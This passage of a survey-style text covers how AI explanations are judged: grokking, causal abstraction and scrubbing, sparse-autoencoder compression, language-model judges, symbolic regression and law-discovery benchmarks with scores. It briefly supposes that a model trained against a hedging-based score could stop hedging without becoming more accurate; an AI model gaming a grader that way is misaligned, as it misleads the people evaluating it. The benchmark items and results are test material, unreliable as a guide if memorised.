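If the hypothesis holds generally, it contradicts the claim that ordinary training favours many small mechanisms that each serve in many contexts. The trigonometric circuit is a counterexample, but it comes from a very small network. No comparable reconstruction of a whole skill settles the matter for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still names grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have shown most completely how to follow a mechanism as it forms. They usually have to identify the finished mechanism first, which is much harder in a model with thousands of overlapping skills.

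### Which networks researchers report

Researchers chose modular addition and Othello because the rules are short and known, so they would recognise a compact mechanism if they found one. A study that inspected a network and found nothing intelligible would be hard to publish. The published cases therefore show that compact mechanisms can arise, but such mechanisms are probably less common than these cases suggest.

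Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles. For networks with two, three and four layers, the shares were 10%, 12% and 6%. The other networks placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and they left these for later study. The test for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may also use a compact method. But the best-known explanation of how networks do modular addition came from a type that was in the minority here.

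McCracken and colleagues note that earlier work concentrated on prime moduli and on representative networks from a few random starting points. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) shows that results from so few runs can mislead. Ootani repeatedly trained a small transformer (11,856 parameters) on modular arithmetic. Three striking results from single runs, including one in which training on a graphics processor prevented grokking, disappeared when many runs were compared. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters rounding errors, changed whether the network generalised in 49 of 300 cases, although the overall success rate stayed about the same. Ootani's networks also did not form the usual circles, even when they generalised.

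Researchers can also miss a mechanism or identify the wrong one. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed only because they used the wrong categories. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the trigonometric method to other mathematical groups, such as the ways of reordering a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, a later team examined networks trained on reordering under identical conditions and found a different method. A neat explanation can evidently convince its discoverers and still be wrong, so researchers need ways to check that it describes what the network computes.

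### Conditions that favour compact mechanisms

The clearest cases come from closed tasks, where there are a few thousand possible questions and one short rule answers them all. Within these tasks, three other conditions also matter.

The first is how much of the task the training data cover. Ootani trained his network to compute the last digit of ab + cd for single digits a, b, c and d, a task with 10,000 possible questions. He counted a run as successful if accuracy on new questions reached 70%. When he trained on about 8% of the questions, none of the ten runs succeeded. With 20%, four did, and with 30%, all ten did. More data removed what had looked like a limit on what such a small network could learn.

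Li and colleagues found a similar difference between two networks trained on Othello games. The network trained on about 112,000 championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the one trained on 20 million random games. The best probe misclassified 9.4% of squares in the first network and 1.7% in the second. The random games were both more numerous and more varied, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of quantity and variety.

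Weight decay has to be strong enough but not too strong. In Ootani's experiments, the share of successful runs rose from 20% to 90% as he increased it, then fell to zero. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold for forming the wave structure. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps the outcomes of 7,560 runs on addition with 23 numbers, across 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. Some runs generalised, some only memorised, and others forgot the training answers or never learned them.

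Training must also last long enough. Nanda and colleagues' network needed thousands more epochs after fitting the training data. This matters most when data are scarce, because with enough data the same kind of network improved on training and test questions at the same time.

A language model's training data meet these conditions unevenly. They may cover addition of small numbers densely, but they contain only a tiny fraction of the possible sums of long numbers, and most subjects have no finite list of questions. Varma and colleagues also expect realistic models to contain many circuits with different efficiencies and learning speeds, rather than just one that memorises and one that generalises. On this evidence, we should expect compact mechanisms in some parts of a large model and collections of partial rules in others, depending largely on the amount and variety of data on each subject.

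## How the quality of an explanation is judged

An explanation can be about the world, as when a language model writes that salt and moisture make bolts rust, or about a model, as when a researcher reports that a network adds numbers by rotating points around a circle. One kind can be good while the other is bad. A language model might state Newton's law correctly but forecast orbits without using it, and a researcher might accurately describe a network that relies on a shortcut. Users of a Scientist AI would need both a correct theory of the world and some assurance that the AI's answers follow from that theory.

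### Linking two facts

For explanations of the world, Wojtowicz and DeDeo take the logarithm of Bayes' rule and split it into parts that match familiar virtues. For an explanation E of the facts x₁ to xₙ,

log₂ P(E | x) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + theoretical values + contextual priors + a constant.

The first two parts depend on the data:

descriptiveness = log₂ P(x₁ | E) + … + log₂ P(xₙ | E)

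co-explanation = log₂ [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))].

Descriptiveness measures how well an explanation predicts each fact alone, and co-explanation measures how much better it predicts them together. Their sum is the logarithm of the likelihood. Theoretical values are features of an explanation that we can assess before seeing the data, such as simplicity. Contextual priors reflect background knowledge, for example that diseases usually cause symptoms rather than the reverse.

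Suppose two street lamps are dark tonight. One hypothesis is that each lamp has its own timer and is dark half the time, independently of the other. A second hypothesis is that a single timer keeps both lamps dark together half the time. Each lamp has a probability of 0.5 of being dark under both hypotheses, so descriptiveness is −2 bits for both. But the probability that both lamps are dark is 0.25 with separate timers and 0.5 with a shared one. Co-explanation is therefore 0 for separate timers and log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit for the shared timer, which doubles the odds in favour of the shared timer. If only one lamp were dark, the shared-timer hypothesis would be ruled out.

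The split between descriptiveness and co-explanation depends on how we describe the facts. We could instead record whether the first lamp is dark and whether the second matches it. The shared-timer explanation makes a match certain, so its descriptiveness would be −1 bit and its co-explanation 0. The total is −1 bit either way. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the same point about a patient's temperature and blood oxygen. A judge who rewards explanations for linking facts, without considering the total, is therefore partly rewarding a choice of variables.

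### Theories that connect everything

Wojtowicz and DeDeo use "unification" for the co-explanation we should expect if a theory is true. A unified theory can still be far from simple. Conspiracy theories, for example, often connect many events through an elaborate set of hidden causes. They also tend to fit the data very well, including odd details that the official account doesn't explain.

Such a theory can fit the events well and still be the worse explanation. Suppose ten odd events occur in one week, and on the ordinary account each had an independent probability of 1/8, so recording them takes 30 bits. On a rival theory, a secret group arranged all ten, which makes them certain and saves the 30 bits. But the existence of a secret group does not imply these ten events in particular, so the theory must also specify why and how the group arranged each one. If that takes 5 bits per event,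 the rival theory takes 50 bits, 20 more than the ordinary account.

All the parts count equally in Bayes' rule. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that people who accept conspiracy theories may give some parts too much weight and others too little. In this example, someone who gave complexity half its proper weight would penalise the secret group by 25 bits instead of 50, and prefer it by 5 bits. The theory also gets longer with each contradictory fact, because it needs a cover-up to explain that fact.

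The framework does not rule out conspiracies in general. If a single motive that took 15 bits to state implied all ten events, the conspiracy would be the better explanation by 15 bits. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that some conspiracy theories turn out to be true. They also leave the measure of simplicity open, so the result can depend on the choice of language, as it did with "grue".

### Interventions, new systems and hidden laws

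A high posterior still does not show that a theory has the causes right. In the earlier example where Y copies X 80% of the time, an experiment that set Y to 1 could tell the causal model from the reverse one. The causal model's log loss would be 1 bit per trial. The reverse model, which expects X to be 1 in 80% of trials instead of half, would have an average loss of

0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 2.32 = 1.32 bits.

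After 100 such trials, the causal model is ahead by about 32 bits, or odds of several billion to one. Accuracy under intervention is the most direct test of a causal explanation, but it can only be used when someone is able to carry out the intervention.

Another test is whether an explanation also works for systems that were not used to develop it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembles 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. In one problem, a language model receives data on 11 materials and looks for a formula describing how crystals bend light of different colours. The researchers then test the formula on three other materials. They use part of the data on each new material to set the formula's constants and the rest to check its predictions, so the test concerns the form of the formula, which all the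 materials share.

An explanation can pass a test of transfer without identifying the mechanism. Kepler's laws, for example, apply to newly discovered planets but do not give the cause of their motion. Researchers who know the mechanism can check for it directly, as in the inductive bias probe on planetary orbits. Huang and colleagues hide a formula in a simulator and let a language model choose which inputs to try. They then score how much of the formula's structure the model recovers, from 0 for an unrelated answer to 1 for the complete structure.

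The hidden formula is a new variant of a published one, because a model might have memorised the original. For example, it may be a published law of earthquake shaking with an extra term for energy lost over distance. This precaution seems necessary, because for 11 of the 118 problems, all 14 language models tested could reproduce the best published formula from only a description of the input and output variables. Such tests can show that a method finds mechanisms, but they cannot confirm a new theory of something nobody yet understands.

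Huang and colleagues also scored formulas for scientific validity, using a checklist for each problem drawn from the published literature. The score is the share of items a formula satisfies, or zero if the formula contains a hidden lookup table or too many fitted constants. When they compared two models' formulas for the same problem, the better-fitting one also scored higher on validity in only 53.6% of 9,279 pairs, counting ties in validity as half, where unrelated scores would give 50%. The figure rose to 66.4% for pairs that differed greatly in fit. In a problem from nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that does not exist.

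### Swapping numbers between two runs

An explanation of a network must be faithful, meaning it describes the computation the network really performs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that faithfulness is hard to measure because we would need to compare the explanation with the true reasoning process, which nobody knows for a complex model. But researchers can change a network's internal numbers (its activations) and check whether the explanation predicts the result.

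Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives a small example. A network adds three numbers perfectly. A researcher suspects that it first adds the first two, stores their sum in a neuron called L3, and then adds the third. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activation of L3. If the explanation is right, it represents 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 3 and 5, but replace the activation of L3 with the recorded one.
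3. Compare the output with the explanation's prediction, which is 9 + 5 = 14.

If L3 instead held the sum of the second and third numbers, the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. If L3 had no influence, the output would stay at 9. All three networks would add perfectly in normal use, so the swap is needed to tell them apart.

The explanation is a causal model with a few variables, and the network is a much larger causal model. To compare them, researchers replace the value of a variable in the small model, and of the matching part of the network, with the value it takes on a different input. If every such swap has the same effect in both, the small model is a causal abstraction of the large one. The share of swaps on which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that a score of 100% means an exact abstraction and a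 lower score an approximate one, which is what researchers can realistically hope for in large networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that many other methods of interpreting networks, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, fit into the same theory.

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use a map that translates activations into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In the example, a complicated enough map could recover all three inputs from the activations and add the first two itself. Researchers would then attribute the addition to the network when the map had performed it.

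Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which can do little more than form weighted sums. But this assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences clearly non-linearly, though it says that no pretrained language model is known to represent a causal variable this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy without assuming linearity.

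### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's 2022 paper *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation by making every replacement that the explanation implies should be harmless. Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The explanation is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the results, and the third number does not matter.

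The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so exchanging A's activations between them should make no difference. Exchanging B's activations is not allowed, because only 6 passes the check. Anything the explanation treats as irrelevant can take its activation from a random input. The researchers prefer this to setting activations to zero, which would put the network in a state it never normally enters.

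The researchers make many of these replacements at once and measure how much of the network's performance remains. In one test, a small transformer decided whether the parentheses in a sequence were balanced. The researchers believed that three components supplied the answer. When their explanation detailed how some of these components worked, the network kept 88% or 84% of its performance, depending on which ones. When it detailed all three, the network kept 72%. The test could reveal more of the errors in a more detailed explanation.

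The researchers also examined induction in a language model, its ability to continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the first time. The standard explanation preserved only 35% of performance. Allowing information to flow along several more paths raised this to 86%. The score does not penalise such additions. An explanation that treats every part of the network as important would keep 100%, because it would permit no harmful replacement, but it would be as long as the network.

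A false explanation can also pass scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot determine which of them a component detects. An explanation may also omit a component that reduces performance on the test data, which makes the rest of the circuit look more effective than it is.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method, later wrote that its main result was negative and led the team to give up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had found a very faithful explanation of a non-toy network. Another researcher replied that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well in a scrubbing test.

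### Bits per token

Description length can supply the missing penalty for complexity. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that rewrite the activations of a language model as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. If k features are active, the list has D entries, and the strength of each active feature takes B bits, describing the activations takes at most about

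k × (B + log₂ D) bits.

For one published autoencoder for GPT-2, k is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. This comparison slightly overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because the autoencoder reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activations. The list of features also has to be sent once, which would take about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. The savings would offset this after about 34,000 tokens.

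At the other extreme, the list could contain a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature was ever active. The formula gives about 2,006 bits for this case. The paper's figure is 13,993, apparently because the two terms in the bracket were multiplied instead of added. The list would also be impossibly long. Such a list corresponds to the astronomer's table of planetary positions.

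Researchers often judge autoencoders by sparsity, or how few features are active at a time, but this can favour a different solution from the one with the shortest description. Suppose two independent properties, such as "large" and "red", are each present half the time. With one feature for each, an average of 1 feature is active, and describing them takes 2 bits. We could instead use three features, for "large and red", "large only" and "red only". The third feature is redundant, but sparsity favours this solution because an average of 0.75 features is active. Description length favours the two-feature solution, because encoding the three features separately takes 2.43 bits.

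Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on handwritten digits and compared ones that had equal reconstruction error. The sparsest had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the least sparse had features that looked like small fragments. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which could occur in several digits.

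A short explanation can still be hard to read, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people be able to understand each feature separately. It can also be unfaithful, because a short list of features that describes the activations well may include some that hardly affect the network's output. Only interventions can rule this out.

### A framework of explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) combines these considerations with others from the philosophy of science. To count as a mechanistic explanation, an account of a network must be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, trace the causal steps and make testable predictions. Among accounts that qualify, the paper treats simplicity, fruitfulness and being "hard to vary" as the most important virtues. An explanation is fruitful if it predicts data that were unavailable when it was proposed.

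The physicist David Deutsch proposed the criterion that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that we cannot easily adjust them to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it mathematically. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit increases

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k is a measure of complexity. If k is the description length in bits, this is the two-part description with its sign reversed. The criterion is weaker than choosing the shortest total description, because a very different explanation might still do better.

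Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods mostly neglect unification and general laws. Researchers usually explain one circuit at a time, even where two tasks share components. The method they consider most promising, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy. For modular addition, checking all 12,769 questions gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. A faithful explanation should allow a much shorter proof with a guarantee nearly as strong. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

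They also hold that the virtues on their list make an explanation more likely to be true. This is easy to accept for fruitfulness, but for simplicity it depends on the assumptions about the world and the choice of language discussed earlier.

### Scoring the text of an explanation

Experts cannot read every explanation that a model writes, so researchers have tried to automate the judging. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 questions about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers. The models wrote an explanation in support of each answer, as a chain of if–then statements. A program then scored the explanations on four criteria:

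- **Consistency:** whether a logic program can derive the conclusion from the premise and the explanation.
- **Parsimony:** how few steps the derivation takes, and how few nouns the explanation introduces that are absent from the question and answer.
- **Coherence:** how strongly each "if" supports its "then", as estimated by another language model.
- **Uncertainty:** how often the explanation hedges with words such as "probably".

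A formula fitted to examples with known answers combined the scores. It picked the explanation of the correct answer in 70–77% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. When GPT-3.5 was asked to pick the better explanation itself, it was right in 43–63% of cases, and people were right in 90–100%.

Consistency was nearly useless, with an accuracy of 51–55%, because the models could construct a valid argument for either answer. Parsimony had some value, since explanations of wrong answers needed about 6% more steps and 10% more new concepts. Hedging was the most informative sign, but it reflects how confidently a model writes, and a model trained to score well could stop hedging without becoming more accurate.

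The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human judgment, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5 as a judge. However, the human judges were the paper's authors, and the score does not measure whether the statements in an explanation are true.

### Language models as judges

A more common method is to give a language model a rubric, or list of criteria, and ask it to grade each explanation. Researchers usually compare its grades with those of experts using Cohen's kappa:

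κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two judges agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

Judges agree best when the criteria are specific. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, judges decided whether each answer met each criterion. The two best language models agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, with kappas of about 0.60 and 0.59. Huang and colleagues' judge, which could run code, reached agreement of 0.82 on scientific validity and 0.84 on the recovery of hidden formulas, within the range for pairs of human experts. For the quality of experimental plans, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 between a language model and experts, and 0.65 between experts. *ChemExplain* (2026) reports closer agreement, 0.92 on a related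 measure, but for the quality of test questions rather than explanations.

Broader judgments are less reliable. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three language models and a group of human experts judged which of two research plans was better, and the kappa between their majority verdicts was only 0.30. Individual models agreed with the experts in 78–84% of cases on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but in only 50–66% on whether its execution was clear. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested language models as judges of passages offered as the reasons why a model classified human-rights cases as it did. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and these figures were unreliable because the test used only 30 documents.

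Agreement with experts is also limited evidence, because it shows only that a language model can stand in for the experts on that task, including where they are wrong.

### Plausible and false

Peter Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and unifying, from "likely" ones, which are probably true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that language models may be better at producing lovely explanations than likely ones, because their training rewards text that people find compelling. If so, a judge that responds to the same qualities would not catch a lovely explanation that is false.

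*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about pictures. Each model saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, either with or without an explanation supporting the answer. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plain one. Explanations written to be persuasive had about the same effect as plain ones.

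The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. They had become more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, so accuracy alone would not have revealed most of the problem. Generic text without specific support for the answer did not have this effect. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna was misled on a second dataset. The judges in this study could check the answer against a picture, while a judge of a new scientific theory may have nothing comparable to check.

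In the rusting bolts example, a false explanation could score higher than the true one. Someone might write, "Blue tags trap moisture against the metal, and trapped moisture causes rust." This is consistent, takes two steps, introduces one new concept and does not hedge. The true explanation involves the coastal depot, salt, humidity and the coating, so it needs more steps and more concepts. A score based on the text would probably favour the false explanation, which would get full marks on a rubric for clear causal mechanisms. Finding the error would require moving the tags to other bolts and waiting to see which ones rust.

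## Equations and theories that models state outright

Some systems output explanations as formulas, programs or sentences, which are easier to read than a circuit reconstructed from a network's parameters. These explanations are often weaker evidence that selecting for accurate prediction and simplicity leads to causal mechanisms, because the designers usually fix the form an explanation must take.

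### Error against length

Ordinary regression starts from a formula, such as a straight line, and finds the best values for its constants. Symbolic regression finds the formula as well. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) describes the main methods. Some combine terms from a fixed list, so they cannot find a formula that needs any other term. Programs such as Eureqa and PySR store each formula as a tree of variables, constants and operations, alter the trees at random and keep the better ones. AI Feynman uses a neural network to test the data for properties such as symmetry, which it uses to split the search into simpler ones.

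A search of this kind weighs a formula's error against its length. Suppose a program is given the distances from the Sun of the six planets from Mercury to Saturn, measured in units of Earth's distance, and must find a formula for the length of each planet's year. In the table, a is the distance and T is the length of the year in Earth years.

| Formula | Number of symbols | Average error in years |
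|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 4.5 |
| T = 2.84a | 3 | 2.0 |
| T = a^1.5 | 3 | less than 0.01 |
| T = 1.12a + 0.21a² | 9 | 0.3 |
| Polynomial with six coefficients | 29 | 0 |

The program can discard any formula if another is at least as short and more accurate. That leaves T = a, T = a^1.5 and the polynomial. Most users would choose T = a^1.5, because it removes nearly all the error of T = a with only two more symbols, while the polynomial uses another 26 to remove almost no more.

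This formula is Kepler's third law, which does not give the cause of the motion, and the search does not favour formulas that do. The formula's length also depends on which operations the designers allow. If they allow square roots but not fractional powers, the same law becomes a × √a, which has four symbols.

*Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) reports that Eureqa recovered 71 of 100 laws from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and AI Feynman recovered all 100. The conditions were favourable, since each law came with 100,000 noise-free measurements and people had already chosen the relevant variables.

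### Physics in the search criterion

Earlier programs had also rediscovered simple laws. *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (2015) credits Langley's BACON with rediscovering Ohm's law and the ideal gas law, among others. In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson made a stronger claim in *Science*. According to the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), their algorithm could discover Hamiltonians, Lagrangians and conservation laws without prior knowledge of physics. A Hamiltonian is usually a system's total energy, written in terms of positions and momenta, and it determines how the system moves. A Lagrangian also determines how the system moves, but has a different mathematical form.

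A program that looks for quantities that stay constant needs a score that excludes useless answers, such as 0 × x. Schmidt and Lipson scored each candidate formula by comparing the rate at which one measured variable changed relative to another with the rate the formula implied. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, concluded that this score already contained laws of physics.

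Hamilton's equations show how this can happen. If H is the Hamiltonian, position x and momentum p change at the rates

dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x.

Dividing the second by the first gives

dp/dx = −(∂H/∂x) / (∂H/∂p).

The program can estimate the left side from measurements and calculate the right side from any candidate for H. For a mass on a spring, in suitable units, H = (x² + p²)/2. When x = 3 and p = 4, the momentum falls at a rate of 3 while the position rises at a rate of 4, and the formula gives the same ratio, −3/4. A score that rewards this agreement favours formulas related to the motion as a Hamiltonian is.

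Hillar and Sommer add that the score is flat for general systems, so it cannot guide the search there. *Science* rejected their comment. Their criticism means that the designers had supplied some of the physics, not that the recovered formulas are wrong.

### Gravity from a trained network

Lemos and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of data on the motion of the Sun, planets and large moons. They trained a neural network to simulate these bodies, then applied symbolic regression to the part of the network that calculates forces. The resulting formula was equivalent to Newton's law. They found it impractical to apply symbolic regression directly to the trajectories, whereas a neural network is quick to fit.

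The network had much of the physics built in. It represented the solar system as a graph in which bodies act on one another in pairs. The researchers assumed that the laws are the same at every place and in every direction, and that Newton's second and third laws hold. The second relates force to acceleration, and the third makes the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. The network had to learn from the data how the force depends on distance and how heavy each body is.

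The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits had none of this structure, and symbolic regression on its predictions gave nonsensical force laws. The data also differed, because a moon is noticeably pulled by both its planet and the Sun, while each simulated planet was pulled only by its star. We therefore cannot tell how much of the difference in results came from the network's structure and how much from the data, but Lemos and colleagues clearly gave their network the idea of a force.

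AI-Hilbert takes background theory as an input along with data. Its designers write the theory as polynomial equations, and the program looks for a formula that follows from them and agrees with the data. It can then use theory to make up for sparse or noisy data, and use data to make up for an incomplete or inconsistent theory.

### Whether language models choose the simpler hypothesis

A language model can propose a theory in words without a formal search or a penalty for length. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether such models choose the simplest hypothesis when several explain the observations. They invented families of creatures, gave the model some facts about them, and left others for it to infer.

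In one problem, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The simplest hypothesis is that all dalpists are rainy. Three separate statements, that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy, would explain the same observations.

Sun and Saparov counted an answer as weakly correct if it explained all the observations and as strongly correct only if it matched the simplest hypothesis. They also calculated a quality score:

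quality = average number of times the observations' proofs use each proposed hypothesis / the same average for the simplest hypotheses.

The proofs use "all dalpists are rainy" three times, once for each creature, and each of the three separate statements once. The longer answer therefore has a quality of 1/3. On 100 questions with three candidate answers each, the score matched people's preference 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length.

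The researchers tested GPT-5.4, o3, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Accuracy was above 80% with one missing fact and a single level of categories. When several facts were missing, adding a second level reduced accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model in that comparison except GPT-4o. The average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, all these models explained the observations at least 20% of the time but rarely found the simplest explanation.

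GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B on every measure. On problems with few levels, their answers often explained the observations almost perfectly but matched the simplest hypothesis notably less often. This gap remained with prompts designed to improve reasoning.

These failures may come from the search (premise 1) rather than the prior (premise 2), since a model might prefer simple explanations and still fail to find the simplest one among dozens of facts. But one of the common errors suggests a problem with the prior. Told that dropants are a kind of gomper, a model answered that every gomper is rainy and that every dropant is rainy. It had found the general rule, and the second statement explained nothing more.

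The test also penalises caution. In the first problem, "all dalpists are rainy" implies that gergits are rainy, though nobody has observed one, and the three separate statements do not imply this. A model that avoided the generalisation would lose marks, even if it had compared both hypotheses.

Small transformers trained on Markov chains learned to follow the simpler rule in their prompts, but that was the task they were trained on. When Sun and Saparov trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on problems like those in their study, its strong accuracy rose by 11.0 percentage points with one level of categories and by only 1.5 points with four levels.

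### Experiments in worlds with altered physics

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can work out unfamiliar laws by experiment. They built 22 simulated worlds with features such as a force that periodically reverses, invisible particles, or a constant drift in one direction. In each of up to 16 rounds, the model chose the particles' starting positions and speeds, then received noisy measurements of their motion. It could also fit the constants of a proposed law to its data.

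At the end, the model submits the law as a program and explains it in words. To pass, an attempt needs a program whose squared error on new trajectories is below 10% of their variance, and an explanation that another language model, using a rubric, scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Eleven models made five attempts at each world. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Average explanation score | Relative squared error | Full passes per attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts |
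|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 made the best predictions but did not give the best explanations. After four rounds its predictions kept improving, but its explanations did not noticeably improve. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to choose a law early and then adjust the constants. The large difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 suggests that results like these go out of date quickly.

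On the 11 worlds that Wiemann and colleagues have released, GPT-5.5's program was accurate enough in 35 of 55 attempts. The published figures imply that its explanation fell short in at least 11 of those 35, or 31%. GPT-5.5 fully passed about 24 of its 110 attempts on all 22 worlds. Even if all 24 were on the released worlds, the other 11 accurate attempts must have failed on the explanation. The same calculation gives no useful minimum for Opus 4.7.

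An explanation that scores below 0.9 is not always wrong. In one attempt, Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force with a constant of 0.17 and predicted the motion almost perfectly, but its explanation scored only 0.5. The world used a "fractional Laplacian", a modified form of the equation that relates a field to its source. The judge treated an inverse-square force as a sign of the ordinary equation, but in two-dimensional worlds like these, the ordinary equation gives a force proportional to 1/r, as in the benchmark's gravity world. A fractional Laplacian of order 1/2 gives an inverse-square force with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.16. If this world used that order, the model had found the correct force and missed only the equation behind it.

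He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, give a clearer case of a missing mechanism. A submission for one of these worlds predicted accurately enough to pass but scored 0.4 for its explanation, while another that identified three hidden kinds of particle scored 1.0. He, Wang and colleagues argue that agents which only try to improve a final score overfit the data they have and do not explore unfamiliar conditions.

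Hidden causes were the main difficulty in the original tests too. In the world with three kinds of particle, all ten attempts by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed because they gave every particle the same strength. In the world with invisible particles, neither model proposed them. Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times as strong as the visible particles could explain, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. Both models were trained on a great deal of science and could choose their own experiments, but neither introduced the hidden variable that would have explained its data.

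A model can also find the right law and still predict badly. In a world with an inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the force correctly in four of five attempts, but those four failed a test in which one particle passes straight through another and the calculated force becomes enormous.

### Requiring a causal model

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, changed the form in which a language model had to keep its ideas. Their system maintains several competing causal models, each with its own graph, latent variables, mechanisms and constants. It repeats these steps:

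1. Choose an experiment on which the causal models disagree.
2. Record what each one predicts before running it.
3. Turn the errors into written rules about what needs to change.
4. Revise the causal models, with small changes to constants or mechanisms preferred over new links or latent variables.
5. Discard any revision that conflicts with earlier evidence.

On DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5's explanation score rose from 51.6% to 75.1% and its full passes per attempt from 7.3% to 56.4%, with fewer experiments. The starting figures differ from those of Wiemann and colleagues, so the scores are only comparable within the study. The model could therefore give much better explanations than it did by default. The system changed several things at once, including the choice of experiments and the checks against old data, so the requirement to write causal models may account for only part of the gain.

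### Predicting a crystal's frequency

In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the causal model a language model states with the true one. A program generates a random causal model with three to seven variables, representing crystal properties such as temperature, radiation and resonance frequency. The language model sees earlier measurements, intervenes on one crystal, and has to predict the resonance frequency of another that follows the same mechanisms. It also reports the causal links and the equation for the frequency.

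The researchers score the links with F1, which is 1 if the model reports every true link and no false ones, and 0 if it reports no true links. With six variables, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting gave these results:

| Evidence | Correct predictions | F1 for causal links |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and chosen interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

If the F1 of 0.47 is an average over attempts, at most 47% of them can have got every causal link right. In that case, at least 45% of attempts made a correct prediction but gave an incomplete or wrong causal graph.

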